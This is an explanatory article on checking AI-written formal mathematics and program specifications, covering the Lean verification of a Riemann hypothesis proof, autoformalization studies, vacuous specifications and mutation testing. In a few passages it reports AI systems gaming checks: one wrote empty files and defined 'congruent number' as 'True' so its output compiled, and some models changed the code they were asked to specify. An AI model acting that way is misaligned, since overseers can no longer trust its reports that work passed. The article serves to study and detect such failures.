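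The formal statement here was faithful to a published sentence, so the answer to Buzzard's first question is yes. Whether it was faithful to what Erdős wanted is a historical question, and only someone who knew the other papers could raise it. It is much easier to ask a current user what they want.

### Definitions that nobody has read

Reading the formal statement is quick when Mathlib already has the definitions. Otherwise the reader may have to get through a lot of code. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Those lines serve only to state the conjecture.

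The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case, but it includes a proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists them all. They consist of some infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In 2026, the company Axiom announced that its AI system had proved the classification in Lean. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines (2%) contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including definitions of sporadic groups that Mathlib lacks.

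When Buzzard wrote about it in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thought the fact that Axiom's code proved the statement was by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right. For this theorem, that is a good argument, even though it sounds circular.

Suppose the library's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake. The real Monster would then be missing from the list. The formal theorem, which says that every finite simple group is on the list, would be false, and a sound checker would accept no proof of it. A successful proof therefore shows that the list leaves nothing out, and it tests all 26 sporadic definitions at once.

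Some mistakes in the definitions would pass the check. If the definitions of two sporadic groups were swapped, the list would contain the same groups and the theorem would still be true, but anyone who looked up one group in the library would get the other. A definition that is too broad would be more serious, because it makes the theorem easier to prove. In the extreme case, if an entry covered "any finite simple group", the classification could be proved in one line.

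A reader can look for such a definition without following the proof. Another safeguard is to have Lean prove known facts about each group, such as that the smallest sporadic group has exactly 7,920 elements. That number comes from the older literature, so it is evidence independent of Axiom's system.

Buzzard had earlier resisted trusting AI systems with definitions, and he suggested a way to avoid having to. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), he considered a space whose points correspond to curves of a given type. Mathematicians could state in Lean the properties the space must have, then ask an AI system to prove that such a space exists. Those properties determine the space completely, apart from the names of its points, so any construction would do and people would only have to check their own description.

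How far a proof supports its own statement depends on how likely someone would be to find a proof if the statement were wrong. Bayes's rule puts this in numbers:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{proof})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{proof})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{proof} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{proof} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a long formal statement is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone attempts a proof. Of the possible wrong versions, nine in ten are false, so nobody can prove them, and one in ten is too weak, so an AI system proves it easily. Mathematicians already had a proof of the classification, so suppose the system has a 90% chance of proving the correct statement. The ratio on the right is then 0.9 to 0.1, and a successful proof makes the statement nine times as likely to be right as wrong.

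Now suppose the problem is open and the system has only a 1% chance of proving the correct statement. The ratio becomes 0.01 to 0.1, so after a successful proof the statement is ten times as likely to be wrong as right. A proof is evidence that the statement is right when people already know the theorem is true, and evidence that it is wrong when a proof would be a great surprise. The 1% is too low for many open problems now that AI systems solve them regularly, and Buzzard's argument gets stronger as that chance rises. For a famous problem, having the statement checked in advance is still much safer.

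### How the Riemann hypothesis was checked

Mathlib contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Levent Alpöge and Claude had a proof. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it at a time when nobody could gain by weakening it. Even if they had left a one in ten thousand chance of an error, the same calculation for an open problem would put the odds that the statement is right at about a thousand to one.

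The statement is also short. With $\zeta$ for the Riemann zeta function, it reads: for every complex number $s$, if

$$\zeta(s) = 0, \qquad s \neq -2(n+1) \text{ for every } n \in \mathbb{N}, \qquad s \neq 1,$$

then the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac12$. The middle condition sets aside the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians have long known about and which the hypothesis does not cover. It has $n + 1$ where a textbook might have $n$ because Lean's whole numbers start at 0, the detail that spoiled the short version of Fermat's theorem. The last condition is there because the zeta function has no value at 1. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns a value there, and excluding 1 ensures that this choice cannot affect the hypothesis.

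Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the next day, certified it under Buzzard's four questions. Much of the detail is in a log by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. The table shows what he had recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the evening of 20 November.

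| Check | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Confirm that Lean processes the whole project | No errors |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Rule out altered definitions | Identical, byte for byte |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Rule out hidden assumptions | Lean's three standard axioms only |
| Compare the five theorems with a separate file of statements | Confirm which statements the code proves | All five match |
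| Run the kernels nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | Avoid relying on one kernel | All three accept |

Compiling projects of this size takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann hypothesis project and obtained the same exported proof.

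The third question is separate from the first because a correct statement in Mathlib doesn't help if the new project proves something else. In a project of 17 million lines, a theorem could have the right name and wording but depend on a changed definition of the zeta function. Members of the community therefore wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement without a proof. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, compared that statement and the definitions it depends on with those in Alpöge's project, and both found a match. Karazoupis's Goldbach theorem would also pass this kind of test if he supplied the separate statement himself, so it matters that someone other than the proof's author writes or vets that file.

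Several kernels written in different programming languages checked whether the proof was valid. They worked from an export, a data file that lists the steps of the proof and runs no code from the project, so malicious instructions in the source could not interfere. Two of the kernels, con-leche and con-ron, come with a machine-checked proof that they never accept a false proof if the usual axioms of set theory are sound. This partly addresses concerns about kernel bugs.

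Some runs did not end in a simple pass. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because it uses a construction they do not support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. The kernel lean4lean stopped on five of the 175,187 files when it reached its default step limit, then passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. None of these runs found an error, but a summary that counted only passes and failures could have misreported them. Lean's own kernel was still checking the export that evening, and the communities' statement the next day lists it among the checkers that had examined the proof.

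Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had helped find the proof. That would be a concern if his log were the only evidence, but separate programs produced the verdicts, and he published the files with digital fingerprints that reveal any alteration. Anyone with a fast machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche comparison in a few minutes.

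Reviewing the formal statement before checking proofs is becoming routine. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, lean-eval, accepts a problem only after reviewers have examined its formal statement. Comparator then checks submitted solutions automatically. The reviewers examine each statement only once, however many systems attempt the problem.

Some mathematicians want more than a formal check. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he argues that he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That standard is reasonable for a mathematician who wants to understand why the Riemann hypothesis holds, and 17 million lines of Lean do little to meet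 it. Someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis holds can rely on the checks and read the one-sentence statement themselves.

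## How often a formal translation that compiles says something else

Experts have examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproved. Few formal statements get that much attention. AI systems now write them in bulk, and often the only automatic check is whether Lean compiles them. Lean rejects a misspelled name or a number where a set is required, but a statement with a missing hypothesis can still compile.

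Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations that compile get the meaning wrong. The first version of the study, in June, used 400 graduate-level statements from open textbooks and lecture notes, 100 each from real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. An agent built on the language model GPT-5.2 translated each statement into Lean without proving it. The agent could ask a specialised model for a draft, look up names in Mathlib, and run Lean to read its error messages. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each compared every compiled translation with the English original and graded it from 0 to 10. A translation counted as faithful only if both grades were at least 9.

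Lean compiled 89.5% of the translations, but only 60.5% counted as faithful. The other 116 statements that compiled had, according to the judges, a different meaning from the original.

GPT-5.2 was partly grading its own work here, so the human checks matter. A revised version from October uses 227 statements from the same four sources and reports similar results. Of the 227 translations, 198 compiled (87.2%) and the judges accepted 131 (57.7%). Three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and found 54 of them wrong by majority vote. Another reviewer checked 70 of the accepted translations and found 3 wrong, which suggests about 6 among all 131. In total, roughly 60 of the 198 translations that compiled were wrong, or 30%.

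In one example, the textbook statement is that a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Many square matrices have no inverse, and for these Mathlib returns the zero matrix. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix is therefore closed under products and inverses but doesn't contain the identity, so the formal statement is false. Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

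People also make these mistakes when they write formal statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had formalized and reviewed by hand. AI models then found real errors in 11 of them. In another 7, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

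The best models' error rate on textbook statements has probably fallen far below 30%. In the October version, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the 227 statements in a single attempt without tools. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% from each, compared with 21% when GPT-5.2 was the translator under the same conditions. It rejected 54 of their compiling translations, but two AI models that reviewed those more closely classified only 4 as translation errors. However, the reviewers missed about one in six of the errors that people had found in an earlier test, and one of them, Opus 5.5, was reviewing some of its own translations. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the models may have seen these public textbooks in training.

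### What compiler feedback changes

Most translation systems send Lean's error messages back to the model and let it try again. Dai, Yan and Lin (2026), in *The Signal-Coverage Matrix*, sorted translations by whether they compile and whether they mean the same as a reference translation. They used DeepSeek V4-Pro to translate 186 problems from ProofNet#, a corrected version of the ProofNet benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the meanings matched. If a translation did not compile, Opus judged what it would mean once repaired. The table gives the counts for a single attempt and for up to three retries with Lean's error messages.

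| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 95 → 131 | 16 → 10 |
| Does not compile | 61 → 41 | 14 → 4 |

The compile rate, which is the top row divided by 186, rose from 60% to 76%. That figure alone doesn't show which of the row's two cells grew. Here, the number of translations that compiled and had the right meaning grew by 36. Retrying repaired 23 translations that had the right meaning but broke Lean's rules, which is the kind of mistake error messages help fix.

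The count in the other cell fell from 16 to 10 because the retry method avoided 14 of the original errors but made 8 new ones, 3 of them on problems the single attempt had gotten right. Lean gives no error message for a statement that compiles, so its feedback could not have pointed to those 14 mistakes. The model probably just wrote something different on another run.

Feedback did more harm in Zhang and colleagues' study. When they added it to an agent with no other tools, the number of compiling translations rose from 54 to 203. The judges accepted 127 of these, up from 45, but rejected 76, up from 9. The agent could take up to 24 steps, far more than three retries. With feedback, 83% of the runs that finished within two steps ended in an accepted translation, against 11.5% of those that took 19 steps or more. Hard statements take longer, but a model that keeps changing a statement until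 Lean accepts it may also change its meaning. Letting the agent look up names in Mathlib as well reduced the number of compiling but rejected translations from 76 to 57. Drafts from the specialised model made no measurable difference to faithfulness.

The result also depends on the judge. Dai and colleagues also scored the translations with a program that compares the structure of two formulas. By that measure, the share of faithful translations was 44% both before and after the retries, while with Opus as the judge, it rose from 51% to 70%. In one case the program gave a similarity of 0.14 to two statements that differed only in how they wrote the same type of function. The retries had often rewritten statements in a form that Lean accepts, and the program counted this as a change of meaning.

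### Searching for counterexamples and contradictions

Simple filters catch the crudest failures but let others through, as *Beyond Correctness* (2026) illustrates. In the system's first run, all five supposed formalizations were empty files, which compile without errors. After a rule against empty files was added, the system defined "congruent number" as "True", which also compiles. Later, it translated only one direction of an "if and only if".

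More useful filters try to show that the statement is flawed. One searches for values that make it false, and small numbers such as 0 and 1 are often enough. Another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but applies to nothing. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench involves the smallest period of a sequence, and an early Lean version required that no smaller number be a period. In Lean the smaller numbers include 0, and every sequence repeats after zero steps. No sequence could therefore meet the condition, which made the theorem trivial to prove.

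Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran such checks on five widely used benchmarks of Lean problems and reported 4,833 findings for about 10,000 problems. Most of the findings are warnings, and the most common warning is that a formula divides by something the checking program could not show to be nonzero. The total covers 13 versions of the five benchmarks, so the same flaw can be counted several times. Only 398 findings come with a mechanical proof that something is wrong. Half of these are axioms in the ProverBench benchmark that let a system cite a claim instead of proving it.

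Faulty statements can make the scores of AI systems too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems that were impossible to prove as written and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions, respectively. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead.

Searching for counterexamples does not expose a statement that is true but too weak. One way to find such a statement is to have an AI system prove it, then read the proof to see whether it relies on a flaw in the statement. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) combined this method with counterexample searches and a full reading by people, and repeated the process three times. It found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 entries (32%) and produced a corrected version, ProofNet#.

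Some mistakes survived all three rounds. Dai and colleagues found two faulty references in ProofNet#. One problem asks for a proof that

$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$$

is not an integer. The reference instead adds up $n$ copies of $\frac{1}{n+2}$, which gives $\frac{n}{n+2}$. It also allows $n=0$, where the sum is 0, so the reference is false as well as unfaithful. DeepSeek's translation was correct, and Opus marked it as different from the reference, which it was.

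### Judges and trained critics

A language model can compare the English with the Lean, which no counterexample search does. Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, give a general model instructions for this task. Others train a model for it, such as CriticLean, which Peng and colleagues presented in 2025 and trained to recognise whether a formal statement keeps the meaning of the original. But judges trained on the output of older models tend to be less accurate on the output of newer ones, according to work that Zhang and colleagues cite.

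What a judge's verdict is worth depends on how good the translator is. Let $e$ be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, $f$ the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and $m$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

Suppose the judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are wrong, the figure drops to 8%, because there are far more faithful translations for it to reject by mistake. This fits what happened with GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 once gave grades of 10 and 2 to two translations with identical text. In nine cases where it accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, Lean could prove the two equivalent, though the identical pair may be one of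 the nine.

The judge's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. When 30% of the translations are wrong, only about 4.5% of those the same judge accepts are wrong, which is close to the 3 in 70 that the human reviewer found. A judge's acceptance is therefore good evidence that a translation is correct, while its rejection of a strong model's work is mainly a reason for someone to check the translation.

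Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but about three in four of its warnings were wrong. Human review is imperfect too. Any two of Zhang's reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of the rejected translations. In one case, both AI judges and two of three reviewers accepted a statement about infinite series, but a later check in Lean showed that it assumed more than the textbook did.

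### Comparing translations with one another

Lean can compare two formal statements, but it cannot compare a formal statement with an English one. *ProofBridge* (2025) calls the first task tractable and the second unsolved. To test whether statements $A$ and $B$ are equivalent, a program searches for proofs that $A$ implies $B$ and that $B$ implies $A$. BEq and its refinement BEq+ use this kind of test to compare a new translation with a trusted reference.

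The search needs limits because any two theorems are trivially equivalent. Lean can prove that 17 is prime and that there are infinitely many primes, so it can also prove that each implies the other, by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion from scratch. BEq restricts how far the search can go. In some of their own checks, Zhang and colleagues required each half of the proof to use its assumption. Limits also make the search miss some real equivalences, so a failed search does not show that two statements differ.

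Most new mathematics has no trusted reference translation. A system can still produce several translations, group the ones that Lean proves equivalent, and keep the largest group. This removes occasional slips, but it does not help when the translations share a misreading.

Suppose a textbook counts the natural numbers from 1 and says that every natural number has finitely many divisors. Two models translate this as

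$$\forall n \in \mathbb{N},\ \{d : d \mid n\} \text{ is finite}$$

and

$$\forall n \in \mathbb{N},\ \exists B \in \mathbb{N},\ \forall d \in \mathbb{N},\ (d \mid n \Rightarrow d \le B).$$

The second is the claim that some number $B$ is at least as large as every divisor of $n$. The two are equivalent, because a set of whole numbers is finite exactly when it has an upper bound. Both are false, because Lean's $\mathbb{N}$ includes 0 and every number divides 0. Translations from a hundred models would also agree if they all failed to exclude 0.

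A search for counterexamples would try $n = 0$ and expose this mistake. It would not expose a shared misreading that makes the statement too easy to prove. In Karazoupis's altered version of Goldbach's conjecture, one model could write $(p+q) \mathbin{\dot{-}} n = 0$ and another $p + q \le n$. These are equivalent, and both make the statement true but nearly trivial.

A statement in a textbook about two continuous functions from a space $X$ to a space $Y$ put a necessary condition on $X$ instead of $Y$. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both copied the error, in nearly identical Lean.

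Nobody in these studies tested the rule of keeping the most common translation. The closest method, which Dai and colleagues call Sample-Filter, draws four translations and keeps the first that compiles. It did about as well as retrying with error messages. Zhang and colleagues ran their agent with eight different sets of tools, and the best set produced accepted translations for 58% of the statements. For 77%, at least one of the eight translations was acceptable, so a rule for choosing among them could raise the rate from 58% to at most 77%.

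### The Navier–Stokes proof

A faithful statement still leaves open whether the Lean proof follows the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show the problem with a school-level example. They claimed that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$, and gave this proof:

$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2 \ge 0.$$

The claim is true, but the written proof is wrong because its factorization gives −1 at $x = 0$, while $p(0) = 1$. The correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Asked to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles, ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean's check therefore confirmed the theorem but not the written proof.

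They then examined a much longer case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI published a written proof, with Lean code, that solutions can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time. One lemma in the paper concerns a smooth function $F$ on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined) whose average is zero. The operator $N$ differentiates a function in a fixed direction, and $N^{-1}$ undoes this. Write $\|F\|_{C^r}$ for the largest size that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches. The paper and the closest Lean result give different bounds:

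$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The Lean version is weaker because it needs control of one more derivative of $F$ to reach the same conclusion. The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves that make up $F$, each with a frequency $k$ given by two whole numbers. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, the wave at frequency $k$ has size at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$. Undoing $N$ can multiply this by $1+|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by up to $(1+|k|)^m$, which leaves $(1+|k|)^{-3}$. The number of frequencies at distance about $r$ from zero grows in proportion to $r$, so the total behaves like the sum of $r \cdot r^{-3} = r^{-2}$, which is finite. The Lean proof uses the power $-4$ instead, so it needs $m+5$ derivatives.

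This calculation supports the paper's bound, so although Lean has not checked the lemma as written, the mismatch is no reason to think the lemma is false. Bastounis and colleagues found a second mismatch in an estimate of the fluid's pressure, where the Lean proof uses a different method and reaches a bound that is hard to compare with the paper's. They say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct.

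They also accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. A Lean proof may take any valid route, and a weaker lemma is enough if the rest of the proof works with it. So someone who wants to know whether solutions can blow up can get the answer by checking the final statement. A mathematician who wants to use the lemma with $m+4$ derivatives has to rely on the paper, and so does anyone who wants to learn from the written argument.

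Bastounis and colleagues go further, saying that the process "may offer no confidence" in the written argument. That is fair for their polynomial, where the Lean proof repaired the written argument's error. It seems too strong when the Lean proof contains a close counterpart of a written lemma, differing by one derivative. Such a proof does not certify the written version, but it makes a serious error there less likely.

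### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

In the same paper, Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can translate all mathematics faithfully. They claim that this is harder than the *halting problem*, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case.

Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one of them, $p_e$, and defines $n_e$ as the least natural number $n$ for which the equation

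$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The author then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$. The algebra is trivial, but $n_e$ may not exist. If it doesn't, they argue, the remark has no meaning and a faithful translator must refuse to translate it.

Lean would not force a refusal. Take $p(n, x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - n$. The equation $p = 0$ has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$ for every $n$, so no $n_e$ exists. But Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses it sets $n_e = 0$ and $r_e = 1$, and Lean accepts the proof.

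The theorem is that if $k$ is at least 9, no program can decide for every $e$ whether $n_e$ exists, even with an oracle that answers any halting question. The proof uses the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which turns any program into a polynomial equation that is solvable for a number $n$ exactly if the program stops on input $n$. For that polynomial, $n_e$ exists exactly if the program runs forever on some input. With the oracle, one could check inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until finding an input on which the program runs forever. If the program stops on every input, this search never ends, and it is a standard result in the theory of computation that no other method using the oracle can always decide the question. Longer chains of "for every" and "there exists" give versions of the problem that are harder still, without limit.

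The mathematics does not settle whether a faithful translator needs to answer this question. Mathlib's contributors translated the Riemann hypothesis without knowing whether it was true. Someone translating the textbook could likewise write "such an $n$ exists" as a separate Lean statement, mark it as unproved, and base the definition of $n_e$ on it. The translation would then make the same assumption as the textbook's author, and readers could see it. Bastounis and colleagues could rightly reply that the formalization is unfinished, but the missing part is a proof, and the translation is complete. Their theorem applies to a translator that must always either translate or declare translation impossible.

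It is also a worst-case result. It rules out a single method that works for every polynomial on the list, but it does not show how often ordinary texts contain such a definition. In the example with $x_1 + x_2 - n$, a single line settles the question. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, even though the halting problem has no general solution, and textbook authors usually show that an object exists before they name it. The jump from 21% to 83% of accepted translations between GPT-5.2 and its successors would be hard to explain if undecidable questions caused most of the errors.

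Ordinary translation can still go badly wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, in about 500,000 lines of code. Other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a reader on the Lean forum, who examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements. He concluded that "0% of the statements here are accurately formalized". Another reader found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly the results that Mathlib already contained.

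The empty-set trick is one of these ordinary errors, and a program can look for it. Whenever a translation takes the least element of a set, the program can search for a proof that the set is not empty, just as the checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues look for a reason why a divisor is not zero. If the program finds no proof, a person can check whether the textbook gives one.

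## Testing whether a specification excludes wrong programs

A program's specification is easier to test than a translated theorem, because programs have outputs. Anyone who knows one right answer and one wrong answer can find out whether the specification accepts the first and rejects the second. Many evaluations of AI-written verified code skip this and report only how often the verifier accepted the result. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, would replace that one figure with answers to three questions:

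1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Is the proof tied to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture the requirement?

They applied these to a published method in which an AI model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each of the 164 small problems in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had nothing to prove about whether their answers were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that used a definition from the specification.

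The prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original method, has no postcondition. The example lists some expected outputs, but Dafny assumes these during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Dafny did prove more basic properties, such as that each program eventually stops. Most of the programs were still right, judging by HumanEval's tests, which 92.6% of all 1,640 passed. The proofs add little to that evidence.

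The proofs outside the 1.9% are not necessarily empty. A routine that doubles a number might have the postcondition $r = 2x$ written directly in the code, which is a complete specification but fails the second question because it uses no separate definition. A definition that is always true would pass, even though it excludes no wrong programs. Vempaty and colleagues point this out and treat a missing reference as a reason to look closer. The 94.7% is more worrying, because a proof with no postcondition certainly establishes nothing about the answer.

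In a system called VCG, every verified component must have a postcondition that uses a definition from the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on another. The number of failures is only a rough measure of bad specifications, because faulty tests or errors in translating Dafny to Rust could explain some of them, and it doesn't count bad specifications whose programs happen to be correct. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed checks that directly examine the precondition and postcondition.

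### A maximum that can be zero

In one of the paper's examples, a routine should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition uses a definition named "MaxCorrect", so the proof is tied to the specification. But the definition only requires the result to be at least 0. Dafny therefore accepts a routine that always returns 0, although the largest number in [5, 3, 7] is 7.

A correct postcondition for a list $a$ and a result $r$ has two parts:

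$$r \in a \quad\text{and}\quad r \ge x \text{ for every } x \in a.$$

The table shows what four possible postconditions do with four possible results for [5, 3, 7].

| Postcondition | 7 (right) | 0 | 3 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is at least 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Result is in the list | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Result is at least as large as every item | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
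| Result is in the list and at least as large as every item | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Trying only 0 as a wrong result will catch the faulty definition but miss both half-finished ones. You need several different wrong results to expose all three.

The faulty definition also rejects some right outputs. The largest number in [−5, −3] is −3, but the definition rejects it because it is less than 0. Testing only with wrong outputs would not reveal this fault, so a specification also needs tests with right outputs.

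### Finding passes that mean nothing

Requiring a result of at least 0 at least excludes negative numbers. Some specifications exclude nothing, and these are the quickest to find.

Hardware engineers met this problem in the 1990s. They used model checkers, programs that test whether a design has a stated property in every possible run. Suppose the property is "every request eventually gets a response". If a mistake prevents the design from ever making a request, the property holds vacuously, because there is nothing to respond to. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. They also found, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model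 of the design's environment.

An engineer can detect a vacuous pass by replacing part of the property with something impossible and running the check again. Here the new property would be "every request is followed by something that can never happen". If the design still passes, it never makes a request. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now include such a step as standard, but nothing equivalent exists for the test suites and commands that AI agents must usually pass. For instance, some test commands report success when they find no tests to run.

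The first thing to look for in a program's contract is a postcondition. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 verified specifications for Java programs, 95% of them written by AI models and the rest by two older automatic tools. It found that 22.7% had no postcondition. In 5.6% of cases, an AI model had changed the code it was supposed to describe, so it is worth comparing the verified file with the original before reading anything else.

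A specification may also have a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that excludes every input. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for these defects by using Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, to try to prove that the precondition is always false and, separately, that the postcondition is always true. If either proof succeeds, the contract is defective. The contract may still be defective if both attempts fail, because a verifier can miss a proof that exists.

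### Running the specification on right and wrong outputs

A computer can often evaluate a postcondition like any other code. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, did this for a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems. Their tool, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into a small program that returns yes or no. They ran these programs on outputs known to be wrong, which they produced by running faulty versions of the solution and by altering correct outputs. The typical problem had about 2,600 wrong outputs.

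Human experts had already reviewed the specifications, but the tool found 60 postconditions that accepted a wrong output. One was for a routine that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and returns [−1, −1] if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted [−9, −8], which is not a pair of positions in any list. The repaired postcondition requires each value to be −1 or at least 0.

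Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions. Others refer to infinitely many values, which no program can try one by one, so people reviewed these by hand. Another option is to test specifications symbolically, by fixing a particular input and output and using the verifier to check whether the postcondition holds for them. Lahiri (2024) proposed this in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*.

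Preconditions also need tests. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the four kinds of test with a routine that returns the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Test | Correct response | Mistake that the test exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input: [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Accept | The precondition forbids repeated numbers |
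| Invalid input: [3, 2, 3] | Reject | The precondition does not require a sorted list |
| Right output: −1 when looking for 24 in the first list | Accept | The postcondition allows only numbers that are present |
| Wrong output: 3 when looking for 20 in the first list | Reject | The postcondition allows any position that holds 20 |

A precondition that is too strict is easy to overlook because the proof still succeeds. The proof then covers fewer inputs than the user expects, as with the size limit in the zlib proof.

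Papers in this literature use the words "sound" and "complete" differently. Xie and colleagues call a specification complete if it admits no wrong solution. Agarwal and colleagues call such a specification sound, and use "complete" for one that accepts every right solution. A report that a specification is "complete" can therefore mean either that it is strict enough to exclude wrong solutions or that it is not so strict that it excludes right ones.

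Whether a faulty specification is caught depends heavily on the choice of tests. Agarwal and colleagues used problems from Codeforces, a contest site where competitors try to break one another's solutions with difficult inputs. These inputs exposed faulty specifications that the site's official tests had missed. An AI judge that read the specifications instead of running them missed 26% of the failures that the full set of tests caught.

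Even a good set of tests leaves some doubt. Wang and colleagues tested AI-written contracts that Verus had accepted, and the tests rejected 23.6% of them. Verus could prove only 63.2% of the remaining contracts equivalent to a reference contract. A failed proof does not show that two contracts differ, and sometimes the reference is at fault. The researchers singled out 61 of their 762 reference contracts for closer review, and 36 of those appeared to have defects. One had left out a guarantee, and 11 AI-written contracts had failed the comparison with it. After the researchers restored the guarantee, Verus could prove 10 of the 11 equivalent to the reference.

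### Changing the program and verifying it again

Someone without a list of wrong outputs can deliberately add a mistake to the program and run the verifier again. If the altered program still verifies, the specification does not exclude that mistake. This is *mutation testing*, and each altered program is a *mutant*. Programmers have long used mutants to check whether a test suite detects errors, and here the same method checks the specification.

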